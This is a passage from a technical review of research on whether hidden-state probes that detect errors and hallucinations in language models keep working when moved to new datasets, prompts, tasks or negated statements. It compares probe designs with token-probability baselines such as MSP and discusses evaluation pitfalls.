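The full set of tests takes a lot of compute. Stacey and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU hours for their experiments, and each new probe design has to be tested on 30 combinations of a test set and a training condition. Their reduced version, ProbeDriftLight, has nine combinations. It pairs each of three test sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA) with the same-dataset condition, the leave-one-dataset-out condition and the mixture from a different task.

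ProbeDriftLight was checked against the full version by comparing every method's average PRR under both. The largest gap was for long answers with leave-one-dataset-out training, where the methods' scores differed by 0.093 on average. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse from a good score to chance, but not to rank methods on long answers, because on Llama-3.1-8B all of their leave-one-dataset-out averages in the full version fall between −0.05 and 0.05. ProbeDriftLight also has no summarisation test set, so it can measure transfer from summaries to questions but not from questions to summaries. PubMedQA is its only test set with long answers.

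### Do the five conditions form a scale?

Stacey and colleagues present the conditions as steps of increasing shift, in the order of the table for TriviaQA. The results for MedQUAD don't fit this order on SciQ or CoQA, even though one question-answering dataset ought to be closer to another than any collection of summaries is. For SAPLMA on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, training on MedQUAD gave a PRR of 0.27 on SciQ and 0.03 on CoQA, while training on the three summarisation datasets gave 0.35 and 0.33. Training on SamSum alone, supposedly the most distant source, also gave better results than MedQUAD on both. Only TriviaQA followed the intended order, with 0.46 after training on MedQUAD and 0.36 after training on the three summarisation datasets.

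These results come from single training runs, and the SciQ gap is smaller than the scatter between random seeds reported for that dataset. The CoQA gap is about three times as large as that scatter, and two other results support it. When Stacey and colleagues graded the test answers with GPT-5 instead of AlignScore, MedQUAD remained the worse training source for both SciQ and CoQA. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average over the three short-answer datasets was 0.11 after training on MedQUAD and 0.30 after training on the three summarisation datasets.

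An obvious explanation is that MedQUAD, with its medical questions and long answers, has little in common with SciQ or CoQA except the name of the task. CoQA may also differ because its questions refer to a passage in the prompt. A summary depends on a text in the prompt too, so the hidden states of a CoQA answer may be more like those of a summary than those of a medical answer recalled from memory. Nobody has tested this. PubMedQA gives a partial check on the first explanation, since it shares MedQUAD's task, medical subject and long answers. If those similarities made errors look alike, MedQUAD should be the better source for PubMedQA by a clear margin. It was worse with AlignScore grading (0.06 against 0.19) and better with GPT-5 grading (0.17 against 0.06), so the three similarities gave it no dependable advantage.

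The order of the conditions also depends on the probe. On Llama's short answers, the smaller version of the uncertainty heads, which use attention, had average scores of 0.24 after training on MedQUAD, 0.16 after the three summarisation datasets and 0.08 after SamSum, which is the intended order. SATMD, which measures distances between hidden states, averaged −0.15, 0.21 and 0.15. We would expect this from the learning theory of Ben-David and colleagues, which defines the divergence between two distributions relative to a class of probes. Two datasets can be close for a probe that uses attention and far apart for one that uses hidden states, so no single ordering of the datasets will suit every method.

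Diversity, answer length, domain and difficulty can all change between conditions, and not always in the same direction. The number of training datasets goes from one to nine, back to one, then to three and back to one. Stacey and colleagues average over several test sets to reduce the effect of any one test set's peculiarities, but averaging doesn't address peculiarities of the training sets. All four question-answering test sets use MedQUAD as their same-task training source, so anything odd about MedQUAD affects every score in that condition. Training on TruthfulQA and MMLU as alternatives, both already in the collection, would show whether the low scores are typical of training on one dataset from the same task or specific to MedQUAD.

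For now, it is safer to treat the five conditions as separate situations than as points on a scale. On short answers, a probe trained on the test dataset itself usually scores highest, and one trained with leave-one-dataset-out usually comes second. The other three conditions have no reliable order.

### Negated statements

When a probe scores low on another dataset, you can't tell from the score which of the many differences between the datasets caused it. Some researchers have therefore kept the model and the subject matter fixed and changed a single property of the text. Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements from two of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation flips each statement's correct label but keeps its subject and most of its words. The probes they tested judge statements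 given to the model rather than its own answers, so the results are indirect evidence about uncertainty probes. But they use SAPLMA's architecture, and uncertainty probes can be tested the same way.

Probes trained on the other topics, without any negated data, correctly classified 81–83% of the original scientific facts, depending on the layer. On the negated facts, their accuracy was 37–41%, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. For companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

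An accuracy below 50% helps show what is wrong with a probe, because different faults produce different accuracies. A probe that detected truth would still be right on about 82% of the negated facts. A probe that classified every negated statement as false would be right on about half of them. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong wherever it had been right before, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The observed accuracies lie between about 18% and 50%, so the probes probably responded in large part to something that negation leaves intact, such as how strongly the subject and the rest of the statement are associated. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude more generally that the probes learned some feature that goes with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different data.

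They then tried to fix this by training on all seven original topics together with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, which they considered surprisingly poor given the extra data. However, two features of the training set make this less surprising. The seven topics contain about 16,000 statements, so negated statements were only about 3% of the total, and a probe could get all of them wrong without raising its average loss much. The training set also included the original versions of the test statements, with the opposite labels. If the hidden states of "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation are similar, a probe that has learned that the first is true is more likely to judge the second true as well. A training set with equal numbers of original and negated statements, and no overlap in content with the test set, would be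 a fairer test.

A probe can also learn to detect negation instead of truth. Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022 as a way to train probes without labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and adjusts the probe until the two probabilities add up to about 1 and neither is close to 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to their pairs. On the last layer, the probe gave original statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, which meets both requirements almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 55% because it had learned to detect negation. A probe that tracks truth must treat a statement and its negation consistently, as Dubanowska and colleagues also argued, but this result shows that consistency is not enough.

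### Rewording, and the difference between a failed probe and a lost signal

When a fixed probe fails on altered text, either the hidden states no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they still do and the probe is using the wrong direction. Retraining could help only in the second case. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the first kind of failure by training and testing new probes on altered statements. Since the training data for these probes includes the alteration, a low score suggests that the signal itself has become weaker or harder to extract.

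The experiments used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and TruthfulQA. The alterations were typing errors and stray punctuation of increasing severity, word order modelled on the *Star Wars* character Yoda, machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation. The experiments covered ten language models from four families and compared a SAPLMA-style network, a linear probe, and a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and reads the probabilities of the two replies.

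Haller and colleagues also measured how unusual the altered text was, which ProbeDrift doesn't do for its conditions. Their measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the inverse of a text's probability under the language model, adjusted for length by taking the N-th root, where N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A higher value suggests that the text is less like the model's training data. For OLMo, a model family whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues found a strong correlation between perplexity and how often the word sequences in a statement occur in those data. When a fixed probe is applied to a new dataset, the distance that matters is from the probe's training data, and perplexity doesn't measure it.

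On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With typing errors, punctuation and altered word order, the AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. This decline appeared on all four datasets, and also for MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Its size is less certain, because the paper gives slopes of both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same probe and model on MMLU. Translation reduced the AUROC more than the other alterations did but hardly changed the perplexity, so a numerical measure of shift can miss a change that greatly affects a probe.

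Some of the decline may come from the alterations. A typing error in the name of a city can remove the information that makes the statement true or false, and a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural, and that punctuation noise in particular is unlikely in ordinary use. They would have preferred paraphrases, but found it hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but differ enough.

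A SAPLMA-style probe trained and tested on negated statements did about as well as one trained and tested on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the trained probe, not in the model's representation. The comparison partly supports this, since the hidden states of negated statements clearly contain enough information to sort true from false. But when every statement is negated, a probe can classify the original statement and flip the label, so it needs no representation of truth that covers both forms. Showing that a shared representation exists would require training a single probe on a balanced mixture of original and negated statements, then testing it on both forms of statements about new subjects.

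### Changing the prompt

Users phrase their requests in many ways, so a probe should also keep working when only the prompt changes. To test this, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first asked the model each question six times and kept those it always answered correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were 15,829 TriviaQA questions, or 66%. They then asked the same questions in four prompt settings. The first instructed the model to be truthful, and the second imitated a persona, such as a hesitant speaker. The third told a story, full of spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and the fourth used realistic requests for help. In each setting, Llama got 5% to 6% of these questions wrong.

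The errors differed from one setting to another. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two settings by dividing the number of questions the model got wrong in both by the number it got wrong in at least one, which gave values between 0.29 and 0.47. If two settings produce equally many errors, between 45% and 64% of the errors in one recur in the other. They then trained a linear probe in one setting to distinguish these errors from correct answers, using the hidden state of the last answer token at layer 15, and tested it in the others. For Llama on TriviaQA, its scores came within 5% of those of a probe trained in the test setting. They found similar patterns for the other models and datasets.

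This is good evidence that a change of prompt alone need not break a probe. If a probe loses most of its skill when it moves from TriviaQA to SciQ, the difference in instructions is probably not the main reason. However, the questions come from the same dataset in every setting, so a shortcut specific to that dataset, such as its harder topics, would also transfer between prompts. For the same reason, such a test should keep each question on the same side of the train-test split in every setting, or the probe may recognize questions from its training.

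The experiment also covers only errors on questions that Llama answered correctly in at least one of the six attempts. It deliberately excludes the 7,356 TriviaQA questions that Llama never answered correctly. Each prompt setting produced fewer than 1,000 errors on the included questions, so the test leaves out most of the model's mistakes on TriviaQA. A probe that transfers between prompts on questions the model can answer may behave differently on questions it can't.

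### Changing which part of the answer is wrong

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) changed which part of a reference the probe was tested on, whereas the prompt experiment always used the same kind of answer. They kept the model, the prompts and the references fixed. They asked language models for academic references on 50 topics in computer science and checked the authors, title, venue, year and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a bibliographic database, using a web search for doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

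Chen and colleagues trained five logistic regression probes on hidden states from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one for each field of a reference. The title probe, for example, used the hidden states of the title's tokens to predict whether the title was wrong. All references on a given topic went into either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't benefit from having seen a test topic during training. The probes had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields, but between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, on the other fields. Differences in error rates can't explain this drop, because right and wrong examples were equally frequent for every field.

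A developer therefore can't assume that a probe for invented titles will also catch invented authors, even in the same line of text. The reason for the failure is less clear. Chen and colleagues infer that the model encodes errors in each field in a distinct part of its hidden states. But both the type of error and the tokens that the probe reads change between fields. The hidden states for a person's name and a four-digit year would differ a lot even if the model represented errors in both the same way, and a direction learned only from names may pick up irrelevant differences among years.

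The results for the year field also make a simpler explanation plausible. The year probe may have learned which years tend to be wrong in this model's references, which would not help with author names. It worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.83, and gradually got worse in later layers. After two layers, a hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself and its neighbours. Two experiments could help decide between these explanations. The first would train a single linear probe on all five fields together. If it matched the separate probes on every field, there would be a shared direction that training on one field had failed to identify. The second would give all five probes the hidden state of the same token at the end of the reference, so that only the type of error changed.

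### Isolating length and difficulty

None of these experiments isolates answer length or difficulty, two of the properties that change together in ProbeDrift. Both would be fairly easy to test. For length, a researcher could have the model answer every TriviaQA question twice, once with a bare answer and once in a full sentence, and keep the questions where both replies name the same thing. The two sets would have the same topics and errors, so training a probe on the bare answers and testing it on the sentences would change the length and form but not the content. The labels would have to depend only on the thing named, because an automatic scorer may rate the same answer differently when it appears in a sentence.

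To test a shift in difficulty, one could sort a dataset's questions by how often the model answers them correctly over repeated attempts, then train the probe on the easier half and test it on questions from the harder half. Each half needs enough right and wrong answers to train a probe. Because the error rate will differ between the halves, AUROC is a better measure than PRR, which can change with the share of wrong answers even if the probe separates right from wrong equally well. As in ProbeDrift, the probe trained on easy questions should be compared, on the same test answers, with one trained on an equal number of hard questions outside the test set.

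## How far probes transfer, and what to compare them with

On questions with short answers, a probe used outside its training dataset usually ranks answers worse than the model's own token probabilities do. Stacey and colleagues found this with ProbeDrift for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, with Llama's score before the slash and Gemma's after. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) needs no training, so it has the same score in every column.

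| Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.34 | −0.12 / −0.03 | −0.14 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.08 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.16 / −0.11 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
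| Uncertainty head, two layers | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.20 | −0.27 / −0.31 | −0.36 / 0.12 |
| SATMD | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.27 | −0.15 / −0.06 | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.33 | −0.11 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.34 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.03 / 0.09 | −0.13 / −0.04 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| MSP | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

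On Llama, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe falls from 0.63 to 0.46 when the training mixture leaves out the test dataset, and to between 0.26 and 0.35 in the other three conditions. The last-layer version starts only 0.09 lower but falls below zero, the level of chance, in two conditions. The middle-layer probe is the only one in the table that stays above zero in every condition on both models, so it does transfer to some extent. But no probe in the table beats MSP outside its training distribution. With leave-one-dataset-out training, the best probe scores 0.11 below MSP on Llama and 0.29 below on Gemma, and the gaps are larger in the other conditions.

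Stacey and colleagues also tested four existing hybrids that combine a density-based probe with MSP. One, HUQ-SATMD, scored 0.59 on Llama with leave-one-dataset-out training, against 0.57 for MSP. It is the only method among these hybrids and the probes in the table that beat MSP under shift on either model, but the evidence for its lead is weak. SAPLMA's average in the same condition had a standard deviation of 0.03 across random seeds, which is larger than the hybrid's lead. MSP also scores higher than the hybrid when the answers are graded in other ways, by 0.63 to 0.60 with ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping wording, and by 0.69 to 0.66 with exact matching.

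The results are less clear on which probe transfers best. Stacey and colleagues conclude that SAPLMA, a simple design, performs best on new data. That is true of Llama, where the middle-layer version leads in all four shifted conditions, but on Gemma it averages 0.24 across them, below SATRMD's 0.29.

The grading method also affects the size of the loss. When GPT-5 rather than AlignScore graded Llama's answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on its own datasets and 0.55, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.45 in the shifted conditions. With GPT-5 grading, training on summaries looks much less harmful. Stacey and colleagues don't report an MSP score with this grading, so we can't tell whether the probe gets closer to MSP.

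### What to compare a probe with

A developer who has labelled answers to trivia questions, but whose users ask about something else, can transfer a probe or use MSP, which needs no labels. A PRR of 0.35 is well above chance, but it isn't a reason to use the probe if MSP reaches 0.57 on the same answers. This argument doesn't apply to long answers, because MSP is close to chance on them.

Token probabilities can be turned into an uncertainty score in several ways, and comparing a probe with a weak one makes the probe look better. Perplexity, the length-adjusted measure that Haller and colleagues used for altered statements, averages 0.45 when used to score Llama's short answers. The middle-layer probe averages 0.46 with leave-one-dataset-out training, so a researcher who used perplexity as the baseline would conclude that the probe did about as well as token probabilities. Most of the gap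 between perplexity and MSP comes from SciQ, where perplexity scores 0.20 and MSP 0.58. This may be because longer answers on SciQ are wrong more often, and perplexity removes the effect of length.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IMDB film reviews, the lowest token score in the whole output detected errors with an AUROC of 0.55. Using only the tokens that state the answer raised this to 0.88. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would beat the first baseline by 0.20 and fall short of the second by 0.13.

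MSP is a reasonable minimum standard for short answers. Stacey and colleagues compared it with eight other untrained methods, most of which sample several answers and measure how much they differ. The best of these beat MSP by 0.01 on Llama, and none beat it on Gemma. But some untrained methods that use more computation do better. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sample eight more answers, group those that agree, and ask the model to choose among the groups in a multiple-choice question. Their confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option containing its original answer. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.850 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 0.763 for the original answer's MSP.

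A new probe design should also be compared with a plain network trained on middle-layer hidden states from the same answers. Without this comparison, a gain from better training data or a better layer can look like a gain from the design. With leave-one-dataset-out training on Llama, SATMD scores 0.35 and the last-layer SAPLMA probe scores 0.26, but the middle-layer SAPLMA probe scores 0.46. Last-layer probes are a common baseline in this literature, and a paper that used only that baseline could report SATMD as an improvement even though it scores below the middle-layer probe.

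The remaining comparison is with a probe trained on the target dataset. Its score shows roughly how well a probe could do with labels from that dataset, and so whether the shift explains a low score. On Llama, the one-layer uncertainty head scores 0.63 when trained on the target data but 0.17 with leave-one-dataset-out training, so it fails to transfer. Lookback Lens scores 0.00 with leave-one-dataset-out training, but it reaches only 0.27 when trained on the target data, so most of its shortfall is not due to the shift.

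The target-trained score also shows how much labels help. On Llama, training a probe on 1,800 labelled answers from the target dataset raises PRR to 0.63, compared with 0.57 for MSP. On Gemma, the best probe gains 0.02 over MSP, and the middle-layer SAPLMA probe scores 0.06 below MSP even on the datasets it was trained on. Because probes gain so little over MSP without a change of dataset, even a modest loss in transfer is enough to put them below it.

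### The percentage of the score retained

Some papers summarize robustness by dividing a probe's score on new data by its in-distribution (ID) score, but this ratio can favor a probe that performs worse on new data. On Llama with leave-one-dataset-out training, SATMD has the highest ratio, at 117%, only because its ID PRR is low. Its PRR is 0.30 ID and 0.35 on new data. The middle-layer SAPLMA probe retains 73% of its ID score but has a PRR of 0.46 on new data, which makes it the better choice.

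The percentage is also erratic when the in-distribution (ID) score it divides by is small. With exact-match grading, Lookback Lens scores 0.29 in distribution and 0.40 after training only on SamSum's chat summaries, so it "retains" 138% of its ID score in the condition ProbeDrift treats as most distant. MSP scores 0.69 on the same answers. A result like this is more likely to reflect a poor ID probe and the noise of a single training run than an advantage in learning about trivia from chat summaries.

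The percentage of its score that a probe retains also depends on what a random ranking scores on that scale. If a probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65, it retains 81% of its score but only half of its advantage over a random ranking, which drops from 0.30 to 0.15. A random ranking scores 0 on PRR, so the same loss of skill gives a much lower percentage there. Retention percentages from papers that use different scales can't be compared, and they don't show whether the probe beats MSP.

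### Studies that find transfer

Vazhentsev and colleagues present well-documented evidence in favour of transfer. They evaluated their density-based methods on eleven datasets, used leave-one-dataset-out training to test them on unfamiliar data, and compared them with methods based on token probabilities. ProbeDrift based its leave-one-dataset-out condition on their design and partly confirms the result through HUQ-SATMD, one of their hybrid methods. However, HUQ-SATMD scores −0.14 on Llama when trained only on MedQUAD. Their finding therefore holds for the type of shift they tested but doesn't extend to harder ones.

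*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov et al., 2025) reports that its uncertainty heads detect false claims well on prompts from unfamiliar domains and in languages absent from the training data. Transfer between languages is a demanding test because the wording changes completely while the task stays the same. The heads' low scores in ProbeDrift don't directly contradict this result, because Shelmanov and colleagues scored individual claims, whereas Stacey and colleagues retrained the design on 1,800 whole answers.

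Changing the task usually hurts a probe's performance more than changing the topic. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang et al., 2024) tested transfer between tasks by training classifiers on question answering and testing them on summarisation, then doing the reverse. The attention-based classifier fitted the training set less closely than a classifier on hidden states but did better on the new task. Its advantage was slight when the classifiers judged passages marked out in advance, and larger when they judged a sliding window of eight tokens.

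Lookback Lens nevertheless has some of the lowest scores in ProbeDrift. A likely reason is that it depends on attention to a source text. TriviaQA questions must be answered from memory, so the model can attend only to the question. The method may transfer well between tasks that supply a source and still be of little use where there is none.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, also avoid using the hidden state itself. Each layer changes a token's hidden state in two steps: attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then adds information stored in the model's weights. Their score compares two distributions over the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. One is the attention on each token, and the other measures how far the change in the hidden state points towards each of those tokens' hidden states. A larger difference suggests that the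 feedforward network, rather than attention, drove the change. They average the score over tokens to get one number per layer, and a small network classifies the answer from these few dozen numbers.

They trained the probe on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three. For Gemma-2, they report that AUROC fell by an average of 8.61% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for a probe trained to predict how much sampled answers disagree. In their full results for two other models, the average AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.71 on Qwen2.5 and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Llama-3. The Llama-3 drop is about 10% of the original AUROC, but 30% of the probe's original advantage over chance.

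The comparison with an untrained baseline is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report perplexity for the same datasets, though not in the same table as the transfer results. The table below combines the two:

| Test dataset | Qwen2.5: transferred probes | Qwen2.5: perplexity | Llama-3: transferred probes | Llama-3: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.74–0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.59 |
| SQuAD | 0.68–0.70 | 0.53 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.64 |
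| HotpotQA | 0.72–0.76 | 0.61 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64–0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.70 |

On the first three datasets, the transferred probes beat perplexity in 17 of 18 cases. On TriviaQA they lose in all six, and two of the Llama-3 probes score below 0.6, although Zhang and colleagues write that every value exceeds 0.6. HaluEval's question-answering part was built from HotpotQA, so transfer between those two is an easy test. Perplexity may also be too weak a baseline. In ProbeDrift it matches MSP on TriviaQA but falls far behind on SciQ, so the transferred probes may beat MSP in fewer than 17 cases.

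Cao and colleagues report a more recent favourable result. They trained logistic regression probes on TriviaQA answers and tested them on Natural Questions, a mild shift, since both datasets ask general-knowledge questions with short answers. Probes trained to predict the multiple-choice method's confidence scores did about as well on TriviaQA as a probe trained on correctness labels, and substantially better on Natural Questions. The metric was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which penalizes poor calibration as well as poor ranking. If the model is wrong more often on Natural Questions, a probe trained on TriviaQA's correctness labels will underestimate the risk of error there, and its Brier score will worsen even if it ranks the answers well.

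### Studies that find little transfer

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on many datasets for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested each probe on all the other datasets. They reported the AUROC, where anything above 0.5 indicates some transfer, and the difference between that AUROC and the AUROC of a method based on token probabilities, where only a positive value means that the probe adds anything. Stacey and colleagues, whose co-authors include Orgad, summarize these results as showing that probes rarely beat untrained baselines on new data. ProbeDrift reaches the same conclusion with different datasets and a fixed number of training answers.

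CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to detect hallucinations in tasks where the model must stay faithful to a supplied text. The probes worked reliably on the task they were trained on but poorly on other tasks. They also transferred poorly from synthetic hallucinations, which people created by editing correct text, to hallucinations the model produced itself.

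CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the probes failed to transfer across tasks. The probes may have overfitted to their training tasks, in which case training on a mixture of many tasks might reveal a signal common to all of them. Or there may be no common signal. Their mixtures contained only two tasks, too few to tell which explanation is right.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) supports the first explanation. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular source of training data, scored on average 25 percentage points lower on several other datasets than probes trained on those datasets. Probes trained on a large and varied collection of datasets transferred much better, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for them to perform well. If this result carries over to ProbeDrift's mixtures, which have 200 answers from each dataset,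 they are limited more by the number of datasets than by the number of answers per dataset.

Adding training datasets helps less when they resemble each other. On Llama, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe scored 0.35 on short answers after training on three summarisation datasets and 0.32 after training on one. The leave-one-dataset-out mixture's score of 0.46 may therefore be due as much to its other short-answer datasets as to its variety.

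### How much the choice of test explains

Stacey and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in evaluation. They point to mild shifts, missing baselines and synthetic test data. The table compares the seven papers in their survey that report beating every baseline under shift with the six others that tested probes on new data:

| Feature of the evaluation | Seven favourable papers | Six other papers |
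|---|---|---|
| Tests a probe trained only on different tasks | 4 | 4 |
| Compares with a strong token-probability baseline | 3 | 4 |
| Compares with a plain middle-layer probe | 3 | 2 |
| Uses only synthetic data for its shifted tests | 2 | 1 |

No single feature separates the favourable papers from the others. The favourable papers tested transfer between tasks almost as often as the others did, and only two of them relied entirely on synthetic data. The lack of a token-probability baseline distinguishes the groups slightly better. Four of the six papers without one are favourable, compared with three of the seven that have one, but these counts are too small to establish a pattern.

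The classification also records only whether a method won its comparisons, not whether it transferred. Two of the six papers outside the favourable group have "robust" in their titles.

ProbeDrift provides stronger evidence because it changes one choice at a time and keeps the rest fixed. In its results, changing either the baseline or the training data is enough to reverse a paper's conclusion. With leave-one-dataset-out training on Llama, SATMD beats a last-layer probe by 0.09 but trails a middle-layer probe by 0.11. SATMD's own score falls from 0.35 to −0.15 when its training data changes from the mixture to MedQUAD.

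Synthetic data can hide a probe's failure to transfer. If one procedure generates the test material for every domain, only the subject changes, while the format, the type of error and the labelling method stay the same. A probe that depends on any of the things that stay the same will still do well. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly from edited hallucinations to real ones, which suggests that this risk is serious. Shelmanov and colleagues used synthetic data for their out-of-domain tests, so their result is good evidence of transfer between subjects but weaker evidence of transfer to text from another source.

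Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on an unfamiliar dataset has learned something that transfers, which answers a scientific question about what hidden states contain. But if token probabilities reach 0.70 on the same dataset, a developer has no reason to use the probe. On TriviaQA, ICR Probe's results show some transfer but no advantage over token probabilities.

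### Why a probe fails on another dataset

The model's hidden states on the new dataset usually contain the information a probe needs. In ProbeDrift, a middle-layer probe on Llama scores between 0.26 and 0.46 when trained on other data and 0.63 when trained on the target dataset. The RAGTruth probe that was close to chance on SQuAD also reached a usable score after retraining on SQuAD.

An experiment by Teplica and colleagues also suggests that probes can pick up more than the surface features of a dataset. They applied a probe trained on TriviaQA to factual questions from another dataset, CounterFact. They blanked out the subject of each question so the model lost the answer, then restored the original hidden states at one location at a time. Restorations that brought back the model's correct answer mostly brought back the probe's confidence too. The exceptions came when the question contained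 the answer. For example, in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" made the probe more confident but the right answer less likely. Teplica and colleagues also had to leave out questions the model confidently got wrong, which are the errors a user most needs a probe to catch.

If the information is present, the trained probe must be reading it in the wrong way. Stacey and colleagues examined this with partial least squares (PLS), which finds its directions one at a time. Let X be a matrix with one row per training answer and one column per entry of the hidden state, and let y hold the correctness ranks, with the average subtracted from each. The first direction is

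w₁ ∝ Xᵀy

The first direction, w₁, weights each entry of the hidden state by its covariance with correctness. If the labels were only right or wrong, w₁ would point from the average hidden state of wrong answers to the average hidden state of right ones. PLS then removes the part of X that the first component accounts for and repeats the calculation to get a second direction. A weighted sum of the two components predicts correctness, so the probe is linear and can use only two directions.

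Stacey and colleagues fitted such models to layer 16 of Llama, using AlignScore as the measure of correctness. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual correctness on test answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Test dataset | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on the leave-one-dataset-out mixture | Fitted on three summarisation datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
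| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The last column shows the same model in all three rows, and its correlation on the summaries used to fit it was 0.55. The direction it learned was related to correctness in summaries, but only weakly related to correctness on SciQ and TriviaQA and unrelated to it on PubMedQA. Fitting varied training data well doesn't guarantee transfer either. Of the three models fitted to mixtures, the one tested on PubMedQA had the highest training correlation, 0.62, but did worst on its test dataset.

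SciQ is the exception. The model fitted on the mixture fell from 0.54 on its training answers to 0.46 on SciQ. The model fitted on SciQ itself fell further, from 0.74 on its training answers to 0.52 on held-out SciQ answers, which is ordinary overfitting because the dataset did not change. A two-direction model therefore did nearly as well on SciQ when fitted on the other datasets as when fitted on SciQ.

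When Stacey and colleagues plot the test answers on the two components, right and wrong answers are partly separate for the model fitted on the same dataset and largely overlap for the one fitted on summaries. The plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions, chosen to suit the training data, and answers that overlap there may be well separated in another direction. The overlap therefore doesn't establish that correctness is encoded differently in each dataset. Results on TriviaQA are slight evidence that the two components miss useful information. PLS did no better with the mixture than with summaries, while the middle-layer SAPLMA network, which can use every dimension, had a PRR of 0.48 with the mixture and 0.36 with summaries.

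A small example shows why the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose hidden states have two entries. In the training dataset, wrong answers have the hidden state (1, 3) and right answers have (−1, −3). The difference between the averages points along (1, 3), so the probe's score is the first entry plus three times the second, and high scores indicate error. In a new dataset, wrong answers have the hidden state (1, −3) and right answers have (−1, 3). The probe now gives wrong answers a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and right answers a score of 8, which is backwards. A probe trained on the new dataset would classify every answer in it correctly, yet the first entry alone identifies every error in both datasets.

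In the example, as in ProbeDrift, a probe fails when transferred but works when retrained. But a single direction works for both datasets, and no hidden state has changed its meaning, since (1, −3) never occurred in the training data. PLS and separate retraining can't distinguish this case from one in which the relation between hidden states and errors has changed.

Training one linear probe on both datasets would distinguish the two cases in the example, because the second entry cancels out and only the first remains. The test is less decisive with 4,096 entries. If the two datasets' errors show up in separate groups of entries, a single probe can add the two signals together and do well on both datasets without finding a shared signal, but it would then fail on a third. Testing for a common signal therefore requires datasets left out of training, and enough training datasets that combining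 separate signals is harder than finding a common one. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports an improvement from training on many varied datasets, which is the best evidence so far that a common signal exists. However, ProbeDrift's nine datasets were not enough for a transferred probe to match one trained on the target.

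## Which design choices matter only under shift

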